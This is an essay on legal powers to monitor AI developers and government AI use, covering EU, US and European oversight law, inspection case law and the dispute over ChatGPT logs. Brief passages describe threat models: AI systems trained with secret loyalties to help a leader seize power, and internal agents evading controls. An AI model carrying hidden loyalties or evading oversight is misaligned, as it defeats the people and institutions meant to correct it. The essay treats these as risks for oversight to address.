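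Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the AI Office asked whether developers test models in environments the models can't break out of. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

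If that is right, the Commission may already have legal grounds for a full evaluation, since Article 92 applies when information is insufficient. By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had demanded access to a model or inspected a company.

| Power | Who must give access | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, data and code (Article 74) | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Formally in force, but the main requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
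| Access for rights bodies (Article 77) | Providers and deployers, through the market surveillance authority | The same |
| AI Office inspections (Article 75a) | Companies with products built on their own models; very large platforms | In force; no reported use |
| Requests for information (Article 91) | Developers of general-purpose models | In use since 24 August 2026 |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | Developers of general-purpose models | In force; no reported use |

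PPC Land reports that enforcement begins in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. This date matters less each month because developers replace their models quickly.

The size of its staff may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 joined the 40, the office would have fewer than three people for each company that received a request. The New York Fed had about 20 for each of its largest banks. With 78 people, the AI Office can read the companies' answers and pursue a few serious cases, but it could not watch 30 developers closely.

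### The Digital Services Act

The EU has more experience demanding access from online platforms. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Like the AI Act since the omnibus, it lets the Commission enter premises, question staff and demand explanations of algorithms. It also has two features that the AI Act lacks.

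The first is a compulsory annual audit. Each platform chooses and pays an independent auditor and must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. Fees may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not sell the platform related services for a year before or after the audit. The platform can black out confidential material in the public version but must send the Commission the full report, which Illinois does not require of AI developers. The platform must also act on a critical report or explain why it won't. But it can still replace an auditor it dislikes, as developers could under most American proposals.

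The second is access for researchers. Since October 2025, academics who are independent of commercial interests have been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data to study risks to society. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Platforms must also let qualified researchers use data that is already public. These rules let many people outside a small office in Brussels look for problems. An equivalent for AI could give outside researchers logs of how models behave in use, although those logs can contain private conversations.

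The Commission has used its powers over platforms, but slowly. In January 2025 it asked X, formerly Twitter, for internal documents on its recommendation algorithm and for access to some of its technical interfaces. That December it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly because the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data. It had opened the case two years earlier. Frontier models change much faster than that, so the power to act before a case is finished will probably matter more for AI than the size of the fine.

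The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a platform builds an AI system into its service. Under the omnibus, officials examining such a system start with the platform's Digital Services Act risk assessments and audits. But they may use information they obtain under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

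## Monitors inside government agencies

Something close to a universal mandate already exists inside government. Every large US federal agency has to host an inspector general, whose staff may read its records, and Congress has auditors of its own. A federal agency can't invoke the Fourth Amendment against them, so a legislature can require agencies to admit monitors by ordinary statute. The EU's AI Act covers benefits offices and police forces as well as companies. Making that requirement work is harder, because the government that hosts the monitors can often dismiss them, withhold their security clearances or buy its AI from a company that keeps the logs itself.

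### Inspectors general

Congress created inspectors general in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to look for waste, fraud and abuse inside federal departments. Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code entitles them to all records and other materials available to the agency that relate to its work. Another law can limit this right only if it expressly mentions the inspector general. The agency must also provide offices and equipment, and its head must meet with the inspector general promptly on request. On paper, inspectors general have much of what Charnock and colleagues want for embedded evaluators at AI companies.

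The section lists records and materials but does not mention running a computer system. If a benefits agency uses a model to flag suspicious claims, its inspector general can read the test results, the instructions to staff and any logs the agency holds. It is less clear whether she may run the model herself on a thousand old claims, although the agency would have a weak argument that software on its own servers is not available to it. She can also compare the flagged claims with other government databases without going through the Privacy Act's usual procedure for matching records. The comparison could show how often the model flags honest claimants.

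An inspector general can subpoena a company but not a federal agency. If an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the statute requires her to report the refusal to the head of the agency, who may have ordered it. After that she can complain to Congress.

### The dispute over "all records"

Agencies have exploited this weakness before. In 2010, the Justice Department and other agencies began vetting and redacting sensitive documents before handing them over, according to *IG Independence Protected by Passage of Empowerment Act* by POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability. By then, the FBI had complied with its inspector general's requests for more than 20 years, according to POGO's *Watchdog Barks for Access to FBI Records*.

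A Justice Department opinion (2015) backed the agencies, concluding that the right to "all records" did not fully override laws protecting wiretaps, grand jury evidence and credit reports. Horowitz (2015), the department's inspector general, told the Senate that the opinion threatened every inspector general, and that colleagues at the Peace Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency had faced similar obstruction. The inspectors general's council, CIGIE (2015), objected that a monitor who needs permission from agency staff is not independent.

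At a hearing that summer, an FBI official pointed out that the bureau had supplied nearly 400,000 pages in a year. POGO's *All Means All* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley replied, "mathematically, all of those don't equal A-L-L". In 2016, Congress passed the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which added that only a law naming the inspector general can restrict access.

Illinois will give auditors of AI developers "all materials reasonably necessary". That wording gives a reluctant company far more to dispute than the word "all" alone, whose meaning took six years to settle.

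Title 5 of the U.S. Code still lets the attorney general stop the Justice Department's inspector general from doing an audit that requires sensitive information about investigations, intelligence or national security. The secretaries of defense and homeland security have similar powers over their own inspectors general. These departments are also the most likely to use AI for surveillance or force.

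### Dismissals

On 24 January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet agencies, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Each received the same two-sentence email about "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

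Presidents may dismiss inspectors general, but they must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons for each dismissal. The Washington Times (2025) traces the 2022 change to Trump's removal of two inspectors general in 2020. Eight of the inspectors general Trump fired in 2025 sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that losing 30 days in office is not irreparable harm. Had she reinstated them, Trump could have given proper notice and removed them again a month later. The rest of the case was still open in July 2026.

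If the president obeys the law, Congress therefore has a month to object. In an investigation of an AI system, the inspector general could still use that month to secure the logs and brief a successor, which she could not do if she lost her network access in an afternoon.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and can read classified data, has fared worse. Trump pushed out its three Democratic members in early 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful (*Memorandum Opinion*). He reasoned that Congress could not have meant a board that oversees the government to serve at the president's pleasure (quoted in part in the National Law Review). In July, the federal appeals court in Washington suspended his ruling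 (D.C. Circuit, 2025). It then put the appeal on hold to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress may not stop the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that oversees Facebook's privacy assessor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the same rule probably now applies to any commission that makes rules for private parties, judges their cases or sues them. On the same day the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition,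 so Congress could model its examiners on the Fed's but probably could not give their chiefs the same protection.

LeBlanc and Felten have a better constitutional argument than the trade commissioner had, because their board only reviews and advises, and the Court left the limits of executive power undefined. But the board's statute does not expressly say that a president needs a reason to remove members, so the judges could rule against them without deciding the constitutional question. In November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the appeals court to side with them.

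The board has fewer than the three members it needs to conduct formal oversight. In April 2026 its staff published a report on Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, sometimes along with Americans' messages. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that the staff largely praised the programme and worried that the FBI might be searching for Americans too seldom. Critics dismissed the report as the work of a single member close to the administration. A spokesperson replied that the full board had adopted the rules for such reports in October 2024.

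The staff may be right. FBI searches for Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. But much of the evidence is classified, so the public has to judge the report largely by who wrote it.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum rules to restrain commissions that a president controls. This has some logic for a regulator, since a commission without a quorum can't act against companies. But the rule backfires for a watchdog board, because a president can disable the board by removing members and leaving their seats empty.

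### Congress's own auditor

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. In May 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, tried to assign staff to GAO. GAO refused because it is not part of the executive branch.

GAO's independence from the executive branch also limits its power. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove, such as the comptroller general, who heads GAO, may not exercise executive power. GAO can therefore report that an agency's AI system is dangerous but can't order the agency to switch it off. An inspector general can't give that order either, so the decision stays with the agency, the president or a court.

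The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a statutory right to agencies' records. If an agency withholds records, the Comptroller General can write to the agency's head, wait 20 days, report the refusal to the president and Congress, and sue after another 20 days. But the president can deny GAO access to records about an activity by designating it as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or his budget director can also block a suit over certain internal documents by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations.

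GAO's power to sue for records is a doubtful threat. GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of his energy task force. A judge ruled that the Comptroller General had no standing to sue, and GAO did not appeal. Congress reinforced the right to sue in 2017, but most disputes still end in negotiation.

Congress can also weaken its own auditor. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half, but the final spending law kept it about the same. Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General, the head of GAO, ended that December, which allowed President Trump to nominate a successor, subject to Senate approval.

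### What auditors have found about agencies' AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, writes the rules for most federal use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Using a model to choose whom to investigate for benefit fraud could qualify, but using one to summarise meetings would not.

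Agencies had a year to bring their high-impact uses of AI into line with the memorandum's requirements or stop those uses. They must test a system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and give people a way to appeal. Someone who did not build the system must review the assessment, but that person can work for the same agency. The memorandum does not require an outside monitor. The agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement, with a written explanation, and must report the waiver to OMB.

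Most agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list theirs individually, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for those systems in October 2024. It required agencies to inventory high-impact uses for other officials, not for the public.

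The published inventories have been unreliable. GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned AI uses, but that 15 of the 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. At the end of 2024, OMB's combined list contained more than 1,700 uses, of which agencies identified 227 as affecting rights or safety. OMB had given agencies extra time to meet its requirements for 206 of those. GAO's July 2025 report found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had grown from 32 to 282 in a year, so the auditors have far more systems to cover.

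An inventory can list only what the agency knows about. When GAO studied facial recognition in 2021, it found that 13 federal agencies did not track which outside systems their employees were using. One agency told GAO that its staff used none, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. A monitor who relied on the agency's written answer would have wrongly recorded that its staff used no outside systems. In 2023, GAO reported that federal law enforcement staff had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches before their agencies required any training.

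These findings are a good argument for outside access, but they also show how late an audit can come. GAO usually works at the request of Congress, takes many months to produce a report, and publishes it after the practice has become routine. Nobody at GAO monitors an agency's AI day to day. An inspector general's staff could do that because they already work inside the agency, but they would need people who understand machine learning and time away from ordinary fraud investigations.

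### When a contractor holds the logs

Agencies buy much of their AI from vendors. An inspector general has a right to records available to the agency, which should include logs the agency can obtain under its contract. If only the vendor can see the logs, the inspector general needs a subpoena and perhaps a court order to enforce it. By then the vendor may have deleted them as a matter of routine. GAO can examine many contractors' records too, but the standard clause for commercial purchases does not require a vendor to keep anything it would not keep in the normal course of business.

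An agency sometimes does not know that it has bought AI. In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had trouble identifying AI inside commercial products because vendors did not always disclose it. A vendor may rent its model from a frontier developer, in which case neither the agency nor the vendor has the weights.

The obvious remedy is to settle access in the contract, which could specify what the vendor logs and how long it keeps the logs, and allow inspectors general and GAO to read them and test the system. A companion OMB memorandum, M-25-22, tells agencies to negotiate rights over their data and monitor how a product performs, but it does not guarantee outside monitors that level of access. A July 2025 executive order on political neutrality in language models discourages access to model internals by telling agencies to avoid demanding weights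 from vendors where practicable.

On a classified network, the vendor may be unable to see the logs and have to trust the agency to respect the conditions of sale. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to give up its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. A vendor's conditions can restrain an agency for a while, but a customer as powerful as the Defense Department can look for another supplier, and an outside monitor would still have to check how it used the replacement.

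### Direct access to intelligence systems

Some European countries let monitors search their intelligence services' systems directly, so the monitors can follow a lead without telling the service what they suspect. The Hugging Face investigators, by contrast, had to rely on OpenAI to extract data for them.

| Body | What it can see | Whether it can stop an operation | What it has published on automated analysis |
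|---|---|---|---|
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | Direct access to the data and systems of both intelligence services | Yes for certain cyber operations since July 2024; its complaints division can also order the services to delete data | A 2022 report on automated searches of online sources |
| Independent Control Council (Germany) | Records, premises and systems of the foreign intelligence service, the BND | Yes, by refusing approval for surveillance of foreigners' communications | Little in public; it reports mainly to a secret parliamentary panel |
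| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Records and systems of more than 600 public bodies, including the intelligence agencies | Partly: the judges can refuse a warrant, but have no general power to halt other work | Guidance on judging whether a use of AI is proportionate |

In its 2022 report, the CTIVD concluded that Dutch law offered too few safeguards for tools that search social media, commercial databases and leaked data all at once. That June, in response to a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, its complaints division ordered the intelligence services to delete five bulk data sets, mostly about people of no interest to the services. An American inspector general could only have recommended the deletion.

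The Dutch monitor's power to stop operations while they are running is newer and narrower. It comes from a temporary law on investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. The intelligence services can appeal the monitor's decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

Germany's council exists because the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the BND's old surveillance rules in 2020. The court also said the law might have to regulate the use of algorithms, in particular to keep them traceable enough for independent oversight. A service that follows this principle can't defend a system by saying that nobody understands how it picks its targets. But the council has no authority over Germany's domestic intelligence service, and it publishes so little that outsiders can't tell how strictly it applies the principle to AI.

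In Britain, a minister issues a warrant, and a judge working with the Commissioner must normally approve it before it takes effect. The judge reviews the warrant before the agency collects the data, but the agency may decide how to analyze the data much later. It could lawfully obtain a data set in January and run a far more intrusive model on it in June. Inspectors can catch this if they look at the system, so access after approval matters as much as the warrant.

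British inspectors have missed serious problems despite their legal powers. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully held data in one of its computer environments for years. MI5 managers knew of the risk long before they told the Commissioner in 2019. The inspectors could have asked to see the environment, but they did not know anything was wrong with it.

No US institution quite matches these bodies. The closest is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. A president can't dismiss its judges, and they can refuse to approve the annual procedures for Section 702. Few American institutions have both that independence and that power. However, the court gets most of its information from the government's own lawyers and has no staff inside the agencies' systems.

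Any monitor of secret systems also needs a security clearance, which the executive branch grants. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to leave these decisions largely to the executive. A government can therefore keep out an evaluator it finds inconvenient by not acting on her application. Few people have both a clearance and experience testing frontier models, so replacing her could take a long time.

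### Proposals for monitoring government AI

In 2024, before the dismissals, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union proposed that Congress create a body like the oversight board to monitor AI in national security, with access to classified systems and a duty to report publicly. Their reasons still hold, but a board built that way could lose its quorum within a week of an inauguration.

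Proposals from 2025 address a worse danger than careless use, which is that a leader could use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such a leader has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, the leader might need hardly anyone. The systems might also have secret loyalties, meaning someone has trained them to serve one person while appearing to serve the state.

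Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to forbid such uses, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and prevent any single official from directing enough of it to take control. They also want experts to audit models for secret loyalties, and several branches of government to oversee how the state uses its most capable systems. In the US, the president can dismiss inspectors general, so they are poorly placed to investigate the president and could not do this job alone. The monitors would have to work for Congress or a court.

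*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars, proposes a safeguard that works without a monitor present. Developers would design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious official would, and the law could require this of agents that exercise government power. A refusal can prevent harm that an auditor might not find until a year later. But a model can misjudge the law, and officials would press hardest for exceptions in an emergency.

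Somebody also has to confirm that the agency is running the model that passed the test, since an engineer could later retrain it to obey. To check this, a monitor would need access to the weights on the agency's own servers and a record of every change to them. Finding a hidden loyalty would be harder. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that no audit could yet rule out significant deception by a company, and a government agency with classified systems has more ways to hide things than a company.

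In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Defense Department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, for launching nuclear weapons or for killing without human authorisation. Congress could reasonably pass such bans before it settles who should enforce them. To enforce the surveillance ban, a monitor working for Congress with a security clearance would need access to the query logs, including any that a contractor holds, and the department would have to keep the logs long enough for the monitor to read them.

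## The privacy objection

Unlike a federal agency, a company can use the Fourth Amendment to resist a state inspector. The amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and since 1967 the Supreme Court has applied it to routine inspections of business premises. Companies that object to a monitor on privacy grounds often have this protection in mind.

The people whose data a monitor would see have their own interest in privacy. They include users who describe their symptoms to a chatbot and employees who complain about a manager in a work message. A developer can give up its own protection by inviting evaluators in, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, but that doesn't mean its users have consented. A developer may also cite its users' privacy when it mainly wants to protect itself.

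### Inspections of business premises

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business refused to let a federal safety inspector search his working area without a warrant. The Occupational Safety and Health Act allowed warrantless searches at almost every business in the country, and the Supreme Court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains that the Court objected to the law's breadth and to the inspectors' freedom to decide whom to visit and when. But the warrant it required is fairly easy to get, because an inspector doesn't need to suspect a business of anything if he can show that he chose it under a neutral general plan.

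The Court had already made an exception for closely regulated industries, starting with liquor and firearms dealers. It reasoned that people who enter such a trade know that officials will inspect them. *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) extended the exception to mines. The mining law covered a single industry, set a minimum number of visits a year and made officials go to court if an owner refused them entry. The Court also stopped insisting on a long history of supervision, because new and very hazardous industries would otherwise escape inspection. This is probably the most useful point in the case law for anyone who wants to inspect AI developers.

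*New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a junkyard that dismantled cars. Once a court has decided that an industry is closely regulated, inspections without a warrant must still meet three conditions:

1. A substantial government interest lies behind the regulation.
2. The regulation needs inspections without a warrant in order to work.
3. The inspection programme is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

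The Court was stricter in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance let police read hotels' guest registers on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck it down because owners had no precompliance review, a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. The review can be modest. An officer can issue a subpoena without going to a judge first, and the owner can then challenge it. Police can guard the register in the meantime if they fear someone will alter it. The Court also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards.

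### Kennels and lobster boats

Lower courts have had to decide which other trades belong on that list. In Kansas, a man who trains bird dogs at his home challenged a law that forbids inspectors to announce routine visits and charges the owner $200 if nobody lets them in within 30 minutes. The law treats accepting a kennel licence as consent to inspection. In *Johnson v. Smith*, the Tenth Circuit (Hartz, 2024) sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the business is closely regulated and, if so, whether the inspections are reasonable. Kansas had regulated kennels since 1991, but that history and the consent clause were not enough to end the case at an early stage. The court rejected the argument that a business run from home is always exempt.

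Maine's tracking of lobster boats is a closer parallel to a monitor who never leaves. Since 2023 the state has required lobstermen with federal permits to keep a tracker on their boats. According to *Amicus Brief* (Shapiro and Burrus, 2026), the tracker reports the boat's position once a minute whenever the boat is in the water, including on personal trips. Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, sued, but the First Circuit rejected his challenge in November 2025 because it considered lobster fishing closely regulated.

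Thompson asked the Supreme Court to take the case. *New Cert Petition* (2026) quotes his petition, which argued partly that attaching a device to a private boat is a trespass, regardless of how much privacy its owner can expect. The Court refused on 5 October 2026, as ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reported, so the state can track about 1,200 fishermen. The refusal did not decide whether the tracking is constitutional, and the First Circuit's decision binds federal courts only in its own area, mainly New England. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit struck down a federal tracking rule for charter fishing boats, partly because the government had not dealt with the privacy concerns.

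Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Thompson, complains that the test rewards governments for regulating more, since heavy regulation and frequent searches help to justify further searches. The criticism is fair, and AI developers could make it too if a state passed extensive AI rules mainly to justify inspections. But the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has been generous to inspectors. In 2021 it held that the state's massage businesses are closely regulated.

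### Three designs under the test

A resident monitor at a frontier developer has a reasonable chance of fitting the exception. The industry is small, and after the break-ins of summer 2026 a government could argue that the industry poses a clear risk to the public, a risk the Court did not see in hotels. It would be harder to show that the industry is closely regulated. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report. In *Patel*, licences, posted room rates and sanitary standards were not enough, and mines have far more detailed safety rules than AI developers do. A legislature would need to set substantive standards for developers as well as send in monitors.

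Whether the law meets the *Burger* conditions would then depend on how it is drafted. Preventing a catastrophe is a substantial interest, and unannounced access may be necessary because a company can delete logs or retrain a model within hours. Because a permanent monitor is always present, officials can't use it to harass one company with badly timed visits. But a permanent presence doesn't limit what the monitor looks at, so the law should list the subjects it covers, such as internal agents and security, and exclude the rest of the business.

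Legislators could also avoid depending on the exception by providing precompliance review. The monitor would have a desk and routine access to agreed systems. If the developer refused a particular request, it would have to preserve the material, and an administrative judge would rule within, say, 48 hours. Daily fines like those in the FRONTIER Act should start only after that ruling. The delay would do little harm to the monitor's work if the developer keeps the evidence intact.

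Giving a resident monitor a desk in a developer's offices raises a separate property question. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, and so owed them compensation. The Court treated inspections required as a condition of a licence or permit differently. A federal licence for frontier developers would therefore make a resident monitor legally safer on this point too, though *Johnson* suggests that a licence alone won't settle the Fourth Amendment question.

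Replacing the official with a private evaluator doesn't remove the constitutional problem if the state assigns the evaluator, as under AB 1. A private party who searches on the government's instructions counts as its agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules as government searches. A developer that hires its own auditor, as Illinois will require, has a weaker constitutional objection because it chooses who comes in. A state-assigned evaluator should carry a written mandate, so that the developer knows who sent her and what she may ask for.

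A universal mandate conflicts with *Barlow's*. A law that let officials search every clinic, shop and law office with a chatbot, including those run from people's homes, would be about as broad as the workplace-safety law the Court rejected in that case. Using AI isn't an industry, and treating all these businesses as closely regulated would turn a narrow exception into the rule, which the Court refused to do in *Patel*.

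A lawful version is still possible, but it would look more like workplace-safety inspection than bank supervision. Officials would choose businesses to inspect under a neutral plan, perhaps visiting more of those that use AI for medical or hiring decisions, and get a warrant if the owner refused. They could also subpoena records, but none of this would put a permanent monitor in every organisation.

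### How Europe treats business premises

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence, and the European Court of Human Rights has extended it to business premises without first sorting companies by industry. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the court ruled against French officials who had searched road-building companies and seized documents without a judge's permission. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), it explained that an inspection without prior permission can be acceptable if a court can review it thoroughly afterwards. The Czech bakery company in that case had neither prior permission nor a thorough review to protect it.

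Most businesses expect tax inspections, but inspectors' powers still need limits. In *Italgomme Pneumatici v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights found that Italian law gave inspectors too much discretion to enter business premises and copy records, with too little control by judges. A law that simply let AI monitors examine whatever they considered relevant would have the same fault.

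EU courts enforce similar limits on the European Commission. In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that competition inspectors could enter the railway company's offices without a warrant. But officials had briefed the inspectors before the visit about a second suspicion that the inspection order did not mention, and the court annulled the later inspections based on what they found. Under the same rule, a monitor checking an AI company's safeguards couldn't use the visit to search for evidence on a different matter.

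A universal duty is therefore easier to defend in Europe than in the United States, since it doesn't depend there on classifying every business as closely regulated. But each inspection has to be proportionate, and a small firm could challenge an intrusive visit over a trivial use of AI. The EU's AI Act fits this approach fairly well, since officials need a reason to ask for access.

### What a monitor would read

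The closely regulated exception rests on a business owner's decision to enter the trade. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash has made no such decision, so a court could find that a developer must admit a monitor but still object to the monitor reading that conversation. How serious the intrusion is depends on what the monitor reads.

| Material | What it can reveal | Why a monitor might need it | A less intrusive substitute |
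|---|---|---|---|
| Users' chats | Illness, debts, immigration status, a journalist's sources | To check whether safeguards catch misuse | Automated counts, plus a few flagged chats |
| Staff messages | Grievances, health, union activity, plans to report wrongdoing | To learn who knew about a danger and when | Messages about one incident, from named teams |
| Customer or patient records | Diagnoses, loan history, job applications | To test whether a system treats groups unfairly | Invented test cases and group statistics |
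| Logs of internal agents | Mostly code and commands, plus any staff files the agents open | To find agents evading controls | Logs with codes in place of employees' names |

A monitor at a frontier developer can do much of the most urgent work with the last kind of record, as the Hugging Face investigators did. But a universal mandate would also cover clinics and banks, where nearly every useful record would be about a person.

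Staff are also more likely to take frank discussions elsewhere if an outsider can read all their messages. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court approved a narrower review. A Californian city checked a police officer's messages on a work pager to see whether its limit on messages was too low. It read only two months of them and removed those he had sent off duty. A monitor could restrict its review of an engineer's messages in similar ways.

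### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company hand over personal data when a law requires it to, provided the law is proportionate to an aim in the public interest. The monitor may take only the data necessary for a stated purpose and must not keep it longer than needed. Data about health, religion, politics or sexuality requires a further justification, and people mention all of these to chatbots unprompted. So a European law on monitors would need to specify which data they can see, for what purpose and with what safeguards.

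Removing names doesn't necessarily take data outside the GDPR. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in it. That ruling would help a monitor who received only tables of counts, but it would help much less with full conversations, because users often describe their job, town and family in them.

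An American monitor's access could also conflict with European law. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data in response to a foreign authority's order, and its rules are easiest to satisfy when an international agreement covers the request. A monitoring law might therefore require a San Francisco developer with European users to show its logs while the GDPR restricted it from doing so. Excluding European users' chats would be the simplest solution, but it could hide misuse that happened mainly in Europe.

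The United States has no equivalent general law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that carry or store people's messages from giving the contents to the government without legal process, but how far it covers chatbot conversations is uncertain. California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act requires state officials to get a warrant for most demands of this kind, although a subpoena can be enough if they aren't investigating a crime. AB 1 should state how its evaluators' access fits with that law. Otherwise a developer could refuse to show them any chats until a court ruled on the question.

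The users' own constitutional protection is also unsettled. American courts have traditionally held that people lose most Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone companies' records of where customers had been. Chats can reveal at least as much, so a court might well extend the exception to them.

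### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The most detailed American dispute over access to chat logs arose in a copyright case. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI and wanted logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations. In May 2025 the news organisations proposed a sample of 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

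The parties agreed on the size of the sample but disagreed about who would search it. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant chats, while the plaintiffs wanted the whole sample after OpenAI had removed identifying details. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of it. The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) noted that the sample excluded OpenAI's business and education customers. The loss of privacy therefore fell on individual users, who were the least able to object.

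OpenAI (2025) made a serious argument against the order. Its software was designed to remove names, contact details and similar identifiers, but not medical details, trading strategies or confidential code that named nobody. People can also reveal who they are without using their names. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users with code numbers in place of names, and two New York Times reporters soon identified one user from her searches. OpenAI also pointed out that the court had refused to make the Times hand over its own employees' chat logs.

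OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample of about 20 million chats for passages from the plaintiffs' articles and produce only the matches, so nobody outside the company would have to read the rest. The plaintiffs' expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant to their works, or roughly 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample. OpenAI also offered statistics from classifiers, programs that sort conversations by topic, to show how people used ChatGPT more generally.

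The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence. They had some reason to worry about letting OpenAI search its own records, because they couldn't check whether it had missed anything. The unmatched chats also mattered because OpenAI's defence relied partly on how many people used ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to news, and the plaintiffs wanted to test that claim.

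District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he found the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting how the parties could use the material were together sufficient safeguards. He rejected OpenAI's comparison with an earlier case where an appeals court protected wiretapped phone calls. He reasoned that ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, and that nobody disputed that the company could lawfully keep them. He also found no rule requiring the court to choose the least burdensome method.

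OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes tight access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

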